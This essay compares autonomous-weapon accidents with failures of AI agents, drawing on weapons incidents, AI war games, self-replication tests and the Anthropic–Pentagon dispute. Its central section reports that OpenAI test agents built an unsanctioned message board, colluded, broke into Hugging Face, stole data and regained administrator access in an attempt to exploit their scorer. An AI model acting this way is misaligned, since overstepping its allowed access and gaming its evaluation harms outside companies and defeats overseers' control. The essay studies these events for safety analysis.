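In October 2007 an anti-aircraft gun killed nine soldiers and injured 15 during an exercise at the South African army's training centre at Lohatla. At first this seemed to be a case of a machine firing at its own side until it ran out of ammunition. *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (Mail & Guardian, 2007) reports the account that the defence minister, Mosiuoa Lekota, gave to parliament. Eight twin-barrelled 35 mm Oerlikon guns, lined up 20 metres apart, were firing at ground targets. The gun at the right-hand end stopped working, and technicians repaired it while the others kept firing. It then swung left and fired along the line.

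Accounts of the firing differ widely. *9 killed in army horror* (Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis, 2007), published the next day, reported that the gun fired hundreds of shells and emptied both of its 250-round magazines while an officer tried to stop it. Lekota told parliament that one barrel had fired 15 to 20 shells in an eighth of a second. *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) gives eight shells in two seconds.

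Lekota's figures cannot be right as they stand, because they imply at least 7,200 shells a minute from one barrel, and guns of this type fire about 550. At 550 a minute, 15 to 20 shells would take roughly two seconds, which matches Engelbrecht's duration but not his count. Emptying both magazines would take almost half a minute. The later accounts suggest a short burst, but press reports of the official inquiry do not explain what ended it, so Lohatla is poor evidence that a runaway weapon stops only when it runs out of ammunition.

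The incident is also poor evidence about software. The inquiry blamed a broken mechanical connection between the gearbox that turns the gun and the lever that selects hand operation, as Semono (2008) reports in *Lekota*. The police also found no software fault, according to Engelbrecht. All the guns were in manual mode that day, with their barrels clamped in position, so no computer was choosing targets. Before the inquiry, an expert from the defence publisher Jane's suggested another mechanical cause, a jammed shell. He said "It is not a robot gone out of control", according to Engadget's *Software glitch "unlikely" to blame for deadly cannon incident, expert says* (2007).

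The main dispute since then has been about negligence. The inquiry and the police found none, but Richard Young, the head of a defence technology company, told Engelbrecht he was sure there had been some. He understood that nobody had fitted the end-stops, which prevent the gun from turning beyond a set arc and cut its power if it starts to. Nobody could have intervened within two seconds, but if Young was right, a simple physical limit could have saved the soldiers, whatever had made the gun turn.

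### A flaw in every copy

The inquiry also examined the army's other guns of the same type and found sheared pins in 10 of the 48. A pin had already failed on a similar gun in another country, but the manufacturer had not told South Africa. The army suspended the firing of all 35 mm anti-aircraft weapons until it knew the cause, according to a ministerial reply published by People's Assembly.

Mechanical parts wear at different rates, so a weak design had so far damaged only about a fifth of the guns. A software flaw is in every copy from the start, but the copies fail together only if they all meet, at the same time, the conditions that trigger it. For example, every Patriot battery with the faulty clock lost time at the same rate, but only a battery that had run for many hours was likely to miss a Scud.

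Scharre contrasts this with human error. People in the same situation often reach different conclusions, so thousands of soldiers are extremely unlikely to all make the same mistake. Suppose that 100 crews each have an independent 1% chance of firing at a friendly aircraft during a battle. On average, one crew per battle will do so, and more than five will do so in fewer than one in 1,000 battles. Now suppose that 100 identical machines share a flaw that some condition triggers in 1% of battles. The average is again one mistaken attack per battle, but all 100 machines fire in 1% of battles and none do in the rest. A fleet can therefore have a lower error rate than human crews and still cause a much larger disaster.

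This problem is worse for general-purpose models, because one set of weights may be running in many thousands of places. The copies are a little less uniform than those of a conventional weapon, since each works from different instructions and text, and most generate text partly at random. A flaw in the weights is therefore a tendency that the copies share, and some will behave well in a situation where most do not.

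The obvious response to a shared flaw is to stop every copy, as South Africa did with its guns. An army can usually manage without one type of gun for some months in peacetime. But if hospitals, banks and software firms all rely on the same model, stopping it may cause harm, so whoever decides will be tempted to wait for more evidence.

### Three missiles and 120,000 actions

Suppose a battery with four missiles develops a fault and launches three of them, one every ten seconds, before its crew stop it after 30 seconds. Now suppose 1,000 copies of an AI agent share a flaw, and each takes one action a minute for two hours before anybody stops them. Together they take 1,000 × 120 = 120,000 actions.

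That is 40,000 times as many actions as the battery took, but the comparison means little without *p* and *h*. We assume that each missile has a one in two chance of hitting something it should not, and that each such hit does 100 units of harm. The table shows two possibilities for the agents.

| | Actions | Chance of harm per action | Harm in each case | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 3 | 1 in 2 | 100 | 150 |
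| Agents that tidy documents | 120,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 12 |
| Agents that manage live databases | 120,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 1,200 |

The agents do less than a tenth of the battery's harm in one case and eight times as much in the other. The harms are equal when an agent's average action does 150/120,000 = 0.00125 units of harm. So an incident involving many agents can be less harmful than a missile accident, or more harmful even if the typical action is mild.

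The time until correction matters much more for the agents than for the battery. If nobody ever stopped the battery, it would launch only one more missile and its expected harm would rise to 200. If somebody stopped the database agents after three minutes, they would have taken 3,000 actions and done 30 units of harm instead of 1,200. If nobody noticed them for a week, they would take about ten million actions. The weapons record makes slow detection look less harmful than it can be with agents, because the battery's supply of missiles limits the harm a delay can cause.

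The arithmetic also depends on the doubtful assumption that we can measure a death and a deleted file in the same units. Someone who thinks no number of lost files adds up to a death can still use the formula, but only to compare harms of the same kind. The formula also assumes that every action is separate, so that 1,000 agents do exactly 1,000 times the harm of one. That assumption did not hold for OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026.

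### The message board at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. The test, called ExploitGym, gives each agent a program with a known security flaw. The agent must exploit the flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag, to prove it succeeded. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work alone and without internet access.

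In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research report what they found during six days on OpenAI's premises. Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of these agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

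The board began when one agent left a request for help in an internal store of software packages that the agents shared. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were posting, many of them stuck on tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board were among those 198.

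The agents then organised themselves. One became a coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of the assignments on the board while it was active. Recipients often passed parts of the work to others. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had received work that began with this coordinator. The agents adopted words such as HOLD and VETO to avoid interfering with one another's work. Some also ran experiments that would probably ruin their own results but give the others useful information, and "recruiters" pressed agents that were running low on computing budget to volunteer.

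The agents did not coordinate especially well. OpenAI quotes one agent's complaint that another had ignored its requests to pause and was blocking its work. Wijk and colleagues found that the group reached some milestones that even a long-running agent probably could not have reached alone. But the agents had not found a general way to cheat the test by 13 July, and some of the coordination may have been a distraction.

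The reports differ somewhat on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they were looking for answers to the test in the company's data, and OpenAI still calls the search for solutions a primary driver. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. The agents had already worked out how to produce the flags, but they believed the scorer would also check whether they had obtained them in the intended way. OpenAI agrees that most of the agents already had the correct flag, so learning about the scorer is the more convincing motive for the attack itself. The attack was an attempt at reward exploitation, but it could not have improved the agents' scores because OpenAI's version of the test made no such check.

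The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to analyse the transcripts, which were far too long for three people to read. They warn that its analysis often reflected the agents' point of view and may have overstated how impressive their coordination was. OpenAI could also redact the published text, though the investigators say that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. The counts of agents and messages are probably more reliable than the account of motives, because they depend less on interpretation.

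### Ten weeks of warnings

The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July. In less than 13 hours the agents went from running commands on one of the company's machines to controlling several groups of machines. OpenAI did not stop them. Many of the agents' runs, including those of the attack's main coordinators, ended early on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues could not establish why. Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents on 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July and later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, but at first it did not know which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

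OpenAI received an alert about other suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it with Hugging Face the next day. That was nine days after the attack began and 12 days after the agents set up the board. But an earlier board had existed since 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note asking others for a missing file. OpenAI took almost ten weeks from that note to understand what was happening.

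Several people had seen parts of it. An internal team noticed an agent using the earlier board in late May. According to OpenAI's technical report, a security tool also raised an alert on 27 June. The staff who responded traced it to ExploitGym agents and their message board, but advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 4 July the agents' traffic overloaded the package store and put it out of service, much as Borrie's malfunctioning weapon disrupts an operation without attacking anyone. Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

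OpenAI has since calculated that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but the company improved its monitors with the incident in mind, so they should be good at detecting that case. OpenAI also points out that the agents ran without the safeguards of its public products. In later tests, giving the model the instructions and software used in ChatGPT could reduce its tendency to break into infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. The incident is therefore strong evidence of what such agents can do together, but much weaker evidence of how often customers' agents will do it.

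### Weapons that share a flaw but do not confer

Conventional weapons that share a flaw fail repeatedly in the same way, but one failure does not contribute to the next. Two Patriot batteries with the same software will misclassify the same kind of aircraft, but neither can send the other a way to get past a restriction. A Harpy that hits the wrong radar likewise leaves nothing that the next Harpy can use.

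In another invented example, 1,000 agents each have an independent one-in-1,000 chance of finding a way into a company's network. If they cannot communicate, one of them gets in on average. If they share a message board, an agent that succeeds can tell the others. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%. If 90% of the agents then follow, the average number of intruders rises to 0.63 × 0.9 × 1,000, or about 570, even though no single agent has become more capable.

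The 90% figure is close to what Wijk and colleagues observed. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% soon joined in. Some recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they expected it to help the group. OpenAI describes an agent that paused because it had no permission to harm a real company. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation.

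Communication can also restrain agents. Some that read the board refused to take part, and a few tried to stop others from transferring private data. When one agent proposed emailing the owner of a dataset to ask for access, another told it not to. A board also leaves a record, which made the investigation much easier. But the refusals and objections did not stop the attack, and agents that refuse to take part do not slow the rest unless they also warn a person.

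Scharre expects a similar change in weapons. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that 10,000 drones that each find their own targets are very different from 10,000 drones that cooperate, because a cooperating swarm could attack from several directions and react together to the enemy. Armies divide soldiers into small units because one commander cannot direct thousands of people, and he thinks robots could do without that hierarchy. OpenAI's agents, however, developed a rough hierarchy, with coordinators, delegated tasks and disputes over shared equipment. The weapons used so far do not coordinate in this way, so their record would lead us to expect failures to spread less far among AI agents than the evidence from OpenAI suggests.

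### Models that copy themselves

A weapon cannot make copies of itself, so *n* in the formula never exceeds the number that people have built and switched on. Whether this limit also holds for AI models depends on self-replication, a model's ability to copy its weights to another computer and start running there without help.

*RepliBench*, published by AISI in April 2025, has 86 tests of the skills a model needs to copy itself. They cover obtaining money and computers, getting hold of a model's weights, starting a copy, and keeping it running. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups of tests when it had ten attempts at each test. This is a generous standard, because a model with only a 6.7% chance of passing a test on each independent attempt has a 50% chance of passing at least once in ten. The models could often rent computers and copy poorly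 protected weights. They had trouble with identity checks and with setting up copies that would survive for long, and AISI concluded that none of them was a credible threat.

In December 2025 AISI reported that success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025. It added that the tests were simplified, and that a real attempt would require a model to complete several steps in sequence without anyone noticing. If a model had to complete four independent steps, each with a 60% chance of success, it would complete all four about 13% of the time. A year earlier, researchers at Fudan University had made the stronger claim that two open models had created running copies of themselves in 50% and 90% of trials. But the researchers had told the models to replicate and given each model access to its own weights, so the experiment left out the hardest steps.

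These results are old for such a fast-moving field, and the models that attacked Hugging Face were much better at breaking into computers. The remaining obstacles are partly physical. A large model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, is a one-terabyte file. Sending it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take more than two hours, and the receiving server would need several expensive AI chips to run it. A traditional computer worm can be smaller than a photograph and run on almost any computer. Small open models are much easier to copy than large ones, but less capable.

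OpenAI's account of the July incident includes stolen passwords and data, but no copying of model weights. Wijk and colleagues found that more agents joined the board as OpenAI launched further batches of the test. When a developer starts tens of thousands of agents that share a flaw, *n* is already very large, so a failure can spread widely long before any model can replicate itself. Self-replication would mainly affect *t*, because the developer could not switch off copies running on computers it did not control.

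### What can be undone

The best reason to think agents are less dangerous than missiles is that people can often repair the damage software does. A company can cancel a stolen password, correct a faulty program and restore a deleted database from a backup, but nobody can undo a missile strike. We can add this to the formula by multiplying the expected harm by *u*, the share that nobody can reverse. If a company can undo 99% of the harm done by the database agents in the invented example, their expected harm falls from 1,200 units to 12, while the battery's stays at 150.

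OpenAI's response in July shows how quickly some of this can happen. In the first hours of 20 July, its staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 repositories the agents had used for messages. Over the following days, the company rebuilt the compromised systems and locked away the weights of the models involved.

In the interview, Scharre says that stock exchanges have circuit breakers, rules that halt trading when prices move too violently, but nobody can call a timeout in a war. In this respect an AI developer is more like an exchange than an army, because it can suspend all its agents without asking a rival to do the same. The suspension still has to come quickly, because 1,000 agents that each act once a minute take 30,000 actions in half an hour. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe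 alert is false, and says it aims eventually to make such shutdowns automatic.

However, *u* is never zero, and for some kinds of harm it is close to 1. By the time anyone intervened, OpenAI's agents had downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories and copied some private data to public pages. Hugging Face could replace its passwords, but no one can be sure of recovering information that strangers may have read. Software failures can also cause physical harm. If a hospital takes a day to restore its appointment system, a patient with a stroke may suffer lasting damage from the wait. A backup helps only if someone made it before the failure and the agents could not reach it.

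Repairing the damage also does not remove the cause if the cause is in the model. When OpenAI rebuilt its package store in early July, it erased the agents' first message board and closed the route they had used to gain control. Within three days, agents running on a model that had trained while the first board existed built a new one. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found keys that the earlier agents had left in storage and used them to regain administrator access. OpenAI had reportedly shut down all work with the research model and its close relatives by 23 July, but six days later it found another version still running.

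## Learned models inside weapons

An AI agent differs from a Patriot battery in that it is learned, general, and free to take many steps towards a goal. A weapon can have one of these properties without the others, so recent weapons that contain learned models can help show which difference matters most. If a weapon with a learned but narrow component is about as easy to test, limit and stop as Patriot, learning alone cannot explain why the record of older weapons is such a poor guide to agents.

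### A learned pilot in a real fighter

The X-62A is an F-16 fighter that the US Air Force rebuilt so that its computers can imitate other aircraft. From December 2022, the Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, used it to test programs that had learned air combat in simulators, largely from rewards. In April 2024, DARPA announced that the aircraft had made 21 test flights by September 2023 and that its teams had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over that period. The last flights included practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Nobody fired real weapons, and DARPA did not disclose who won.

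Safety pilots sat in the cockpit and could switch the program off. DARPA reported that they never needed to during the dogfights, in which the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their combined speed, they would have covered that distance in little more than a second, so a pilot who noticed a mistake then could hardly have prevented a collision. The Air Force therefore also relied on limits that the aircraft's systems enforced. When the program exceeded a limit, those systems could disconnect it and return control to a pilot.

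An earlier contest shows why such limits were useful. In 2020 a program by a small company, Heron Systems, beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in a simulator. It won many exchanges with head-on gun attacks, which American pilots are not allowed to practise because of the risk of collision. Engineers could not have found this tendency by reading the program's weights, but they did not need to, because distance, height and acceleration are easy to measure and a separate system can enforce limits on them whatever commands the program gives.

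The same method works for an AI agent when the unwanted outcome can be measured, such as spending more than $100 or writing outside a certain folder. It is of little use against an agent that misleads its user, because no instrument measures that.

The trials are modest evidence of reliability. Even 21 flights without a failure would rule out only failure rates above about 13%, and the software changed by an average of 4,800 lines per flight. But the trials suggest that when a learned controller's only outputs are commands to an aircraft's controls, engineers can test it in stages, much as they test new aircraft.

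### Terminal guidance in Ukraine

Drones carry out roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides of the war in Ukraine, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande for CSIS, a Washington research institute. Most of these drones depend on a radio link to a pilot, who steers by live video, and it can take three to six people to operate one small drone. The link often fails near the end of the flight, when the drone drops low and nears enemy jammers.

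Terminal guidance takes over at that point. The pilot marks a target on the screen while the link still works. Image-recognition software then finds the same object in each new camera frame, and the autopilot steers towards it until impact. In a 2025 report, Bondar estimated that autonomous guidance raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, guidance reduces the number of drones needed per hit from about seven to fewer than two.

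These are battlefield estimates, not results from a controlled trial. They measure only whether a drone hit what its crew aimed at, not how often the software switched to another vehicle or the crew marked the wrong one. But the damage from either mistake is limited, because a person chose the target shortly before impact and the drone carries one warhead. In Scharre's comparison of anti-radar weapons, the drone would belong beside the HARM missile, even though it recognises targets with a learned system.

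Other drones leave more to the software. In Operation Spiderweb, a Ukrainian attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators selected groups of targets on their screens. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) reports that each drone could then carry on after losing its radio signal, identify and rank targets by camera, and detonate on impact. Russia's V2U, which Ukrainian intelligence calls an autonomous munition, can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator.

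Bondar and Mande write that nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy and that Russia has come closest, but later in the same paper they write that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. The two statements could both be true under different definitions. They use "end-to-end" to mean that a drone receives a goal and works out its own route, target and method of attack. The Pentagon's definition requires only that a weapon select and engage targets, which Harpy could do in the 1990s.

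### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known claim that an autonomous weapon hunted people concerns the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone. In a 2021 report, a UN panel of experts described how government forces in Libya had attacked retreating opponents and their supply convoys the year before. The panel listed the Kargu-2 among the weapons used and wrote that such weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator.

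The panel did not state that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone, or present evidence that the drones were operating autonomously during the attack, but many news outlets reported it as the first time a robot had decided by itself to kill someone. According to Just Security, the manufacturer, STM, says a human operator fully performs precision strikes with the Kargu-2, and disputes that the weapon was fully autonomous. STM has a commercial reason to dispute this, but it may be right. Wreckage shows which drone was used, but not necessarily whether it was operating autonomously.

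The Kargu-2 is therefore weak evidence about how learned weapons behave. Even if it did attack by itself, it would have resembled a Harpy with a camera and a target profile that nobody could fully interpret. It would still have had one warhead and a short flight, and it could have affected only what it could crash into.

### Drone boats off California

Failures of autonomous equipment do not always involve its learned parts. In August 2025 Reuters reported that a software fault had stalled a drone boat during a US Navy test off California. While officials tried to fix the problem, another drone boat ran into the stalled boat's side, jumped over its deck and landed back in the water. Some weeks earlier, a drone boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it, throwing the support boat's captain into the sea. The captain survived. Reuters's sources blamed software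 failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from another company.

That November, the Wall Street Journal described a different trial, held in May. More than a dozen boats running software from Anduril, an American defence company, rejected their commands and went idle as a precaution, which left them drifting in the way of other vessels. Sailors warned afterwards of a danger to life. Anduril replied that failures are a normal part of developing weapons, which is reasonable as long as they happen in trials.

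The published accounts describe faulty connections between systems and mistakes by people, and do not attribute the failures to anything a model had learned, so these trials should not be counted as evidence that learned systems are unsafe. They are still useful to people who build AI agents because they show that stopping is not always safe. An agent that halts halfway through moving a hospital's records can also cause problems for the people who use them.

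### Language models in simulated crises

No public evidence shows a general-purpose model choosing and attacking targets on its own in a real war. Researchers have put such models in charge of imaginary countries in war games. A model in these games can only choose from a menu of actions, so the games help separate the effects of generality from the effects of free access to computers or weapons.

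Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues published the best-known early study in January 2024. In each simulation, eight copies of the same model each ran a fictional country for 14 simulated days. Each day, the countries chose from 27 kinds of action, from peace talks to a nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in scenarios that began with peace, an invasion or a cyberattack. All five sometimes escalated in ways that were hard to predict, often through arms races, and in rare cases a country used nuclear weapons. The most extreme model produced the justification "We have it! Let's use it" for one nuclear attack. It was a version of GPT-4 without the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm.

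Those models are obsolete, and the worst of them was never a consumer product. In February 2026, Kenneth Payne, a strategist at King's College London, published an experiment with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models played 21 games against one another as leaders of rival nuclear powers, over 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and an action, which could differ to allow bluffing. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

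At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 20 of the 21 games (95%). No model surrendered or gave in completely, however badly it was losing. The reasoning was much better than in 2024. The models built reputations, used them to deceive, and reasoned about what their opponents believed.

Several features of the design make the 95% hard to interpret. A game about a nuclear crisis that has nuclear options and a winner encourages players to use those options. The models may well have recognised that nobody would die. Payne also included accidents, in which an action turned out more severe than the one the model chose, and these occurred in 86% of the games. Most importantly, he did not have people play the same games, so we cannot tell whether the models were more warlike than people would have been. In an earlier war game, Max Lamparth and colleagues did compare older models with more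 than 100 national security experts. They found considerable overall agreement but significant differences in the specific actions chosen.

Payne's finding about deadlines is more informative than the headline figure. GPT-5.2 was restrained, even passive, in games with no fixed end, but escalated sharply under a stated deadline. Anyone who had tested it only in open-ended games would have judged it cautious. Nobody could have calculated the effect of a deadline on GPT-5.2 in the way that engineers could calculate when Patriot's clock would fail. Other conditions that no one has thought to vary may change its behaviour as much.

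Payne is concerned about models that advise people, particularly when there is little time. He does not think any government is about to give a model control of its nuclear weapons. The Senate's 2026 defence bill would forbid using AI to decide on a nuclear launch, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. But a model that tends to recommend escalation could affect such a decision without making it.

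### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026, whether general-purpose models belong in weapons became a legal dispute. Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million and wanted to keep two restrictions on the use of Claude. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* explains that the company would not allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons. It did not object to military use in general. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* quotes the Washington Post as reporting that in March the US military was still using Claude in its bombing campaign against Iran.

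Anthropic's argument about weapons was mainly technical. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that frontier models were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, and that the company would not knowingly supply a product that endangered soldiers and civilians. He added that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, and offered to work with the Pentagon on making the models more reliable. His claim about reliability applies to general-purpose models rather than to all autonomous weapons, since systems such as Phalanx can shoot down missiles without a language model.

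The Pentagon replied that once it acquires a technology, it must be free to use it for any lawful purpose, and that private suppliers cannot decide how it conducts operations. There is a good case for this. Elected governments, unlike a company's managers, are accountable for how they fight, and a commander could be in serious trouble if a model refused a lawful task during a battle. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) quotes a January speech at SpaceX in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had made the more general argument that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment".

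On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had historically reserved for foreign adversaries. Military contractors would have had to cut commercial ties with it. Anthropic sued in California and in Washington, under different laws, and the results so far conflict:

| Date (2026) | Court | Result |
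|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Federal district court, California | Temporarily blocks the designation |
| 27 August | Same court | Finds the designation illegal and blocks it permanently |
| 25 September | Federal appeals court, Washington | Upholds a parallel designation by two votes to one |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had wanted to punish Anthropic for criticising it in public. She accepted that the Pentagon may choose any supplier it likes. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that she also found that Anthropic had no backdoor access to the models in national security systems, and that its technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

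The appeals court in Washington considered a separate rule, under which Anthropic's motives did not matter. The majority relied on the company's statement that it builds restrictions into Claude. Judge Gregory Katsas concluded that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" the company might alter Claude to stop it performing authorised tasks (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and can bar contractors from using it in defence work, but the ruling does not cover the rest of the government. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

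Neither court decided whether Claude is reliable enough for an autonomous weapon, but the appeals court's reasoning identifies a control problem that older weapons did not have. A manufacturer could make a Patriot battery refuse certain orders only by writing a rule that the Army could find. An AI developer can train a model to be inclined to refuse certain orders, and the customer cannot determine exactly what would trigger a refusal by reading the weights. This is true of every supplier's models, including those trained to refuse nothing, since a customer cannot verify that either.

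OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within days of the breakdown. According to the terms it published, the Pentagon will not use OpenAI's models to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. How much this excludes depends on department policy, mainly Directive 3000.09.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons, in November 2012. The Federation of American Scientists reported at the time that the directive was meant to make unintended engagements less likely and less harmful, whether they came from human error, coding mistakes or enemy interference. The Pentagon revised it in January 2023. Human Rights Watch (2023) judged that the new version did not radically change the policy, and called it an inadequate response to the ethical and legal concerns about such weapons.

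The directive's central rule is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not require a human to approve each attack. A Harpy crew, for example, can exercise judgment by choosing the search area, without approving the final target. The US mission to the UN explained in 2016 that the wording was flexible on purpose, because the right level of judgment depends on the circumstances. People often misread the rule as requiring approval of each attack. In 2021 an Army colonel working on defences against drones said that existing policy required this, and CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* calls him "simply wrong". In 2026 a Pentagon official still told NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop".

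The directive also requires realistic testing, including against an enemy who adapts. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask for further instructions. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding. Breaking Defense notes that the deputy secretary may waive either review for urgent military need. Weapons such as Phalanx, which defend a ship or base against sudden attack under an operator's supervision, do not need these reviews.

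Outsiders cannot judge how well the reviews work. Michael Horowitz, then the official in charge of the policy, confirmed in FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* that no part of the Pentagon had triggered the full process before the 2023 revision. Later that year, a spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. The reviews may have stopped bad projects early, or developers may have designed weapons to avoid review.

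The directive is less strict about a weapon that attacks only a "specific target group" an operator has selected. Just Security gives the example of a drone swarm sent to destroy a formation of tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. If the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, it is unclear whether the swarm may search for them one by one. The operator approved an attack on that formation, but the software would now determine which tanks had belonged to it.

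### Which requirements a general-purpose model could meet

A Senate committee has proposed more exact requirements for human judgment. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, operators would need to be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control, and the system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The table applies this proposal and the directive to a drone's image tracker and to a general-purpose model controlling an attack.

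| Requirement | Image tracker | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic tests against an enemy who adapts | Feasible for a known list of vehicles, weather and disguises | Feasible only if the task and inputs are narrow |
| Attacks end within the intended time and area | The battery and warhead limit them | Separate software or hardware must limit them |
| Operators can intervene | Only while the radio link works | Only if the means of stopping it do not depend on the model |
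| Records of target data and logic | Video and match scores, if sent before impact | Inputs and written reasoning, which may omit the real cause |

Testing is the hardest requirement for a general-purpose model to meet, although its knowledge would sometimes help. In a 2023 book, Scharre describes US Marines who spent several days helping engineers train a system to detect people. Eight of them then tried to approach it undetected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one disguised himself as a fir tree. The system detected none of the eight. A current general-purpose model would probably flag a moving cardboard box as suspicious without any training on boxes.

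But the same knowledge gives an enemy new ways to interfere. In 2021 OpenAI researchers stuck a handwritten label reading "iPod" on an apple, and a model that had learned to connect pictures with text identified the apple as an iPod. Newer models are harder to fool in that way, but hidden instructions in web pages can still redirect AI agents. An enemy who knew that a weapon could read would try to mislead it with written messages, and testers could not list every message the enemy might use.

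The other requirements are easier to meet. A model can meet them if engineers enclose it, as they did the learned pilot in the X-62A, in limits that work whatever it outputs. For example, a model that can only label pictures of one empty valley "tank" or "not a tank", inside a weapon with one warhead, is not much harder to contain than an image tracker, because its generality can cause little trouble there. It may still be a poor choice, since it is slower and needs more computing power.

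So learning alone does not break the analogy with older weapons. Engineers can no longer read the target profile, which makes errors harder to foresee, but the methods that limit damage still work. Taking many steps doesn't break the analogy either. The X-62A's program took a great many steps in every dogfight, and each one could only move the aircraft. OpenAI's agents differ from that program in the range of things a step could do, such as writing code, using a stolen password or recruiting another agent. A narrow program could not have made much use of that range. Generality and a wide choice of actions are therefore most troublesome in combination, and a developer who cannot make a general model predictable can still restrict its actions.

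### Software that plans attacks

General-purpose models are more likely to enter warfare as planners than inside a missile, and the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* offers much less protection when they do. It excludes autonomous systems that are not weapons, as well as "cyberspace capabilities". Horowitz told reporters in 2023 that other policies already governed these cyber capabilities, according to DefenseScoop. But the most serious incidents with AI agents in 2026 were computer break-ins, so the best-known American policy on autonomous weapons does not apply to the kind of attack that agents have already carried out.

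Planning software can influence an attack long before anyone fires. In the first days of the war with Iran, American forces struck a school in the city of Minab and killed an estimated 120 children. NOTUS reports that the United States had labelled the school a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data, and that Claude reportedly helped to orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the war's first 24 hours. These reports do not establish that a model selected the school, but at such a pace a final human approval may achieve little. One officer reviewing all 1,000 attacks without a break would have had less than a minute and a half for each, and even a careful look at the target file would not have revealed that it was old.

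The Pentagon expects the software's role to grow. In April 2026 it approved new targeting doctrine but did not publish it. Bloomberg reviewed the document, and NDTV carried its report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine says that humans currently initiate actions, and it envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also suggests that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems, while warning of serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official responded that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. That statement is about present systems, so it does not contradict what the doctrine says about future ones.

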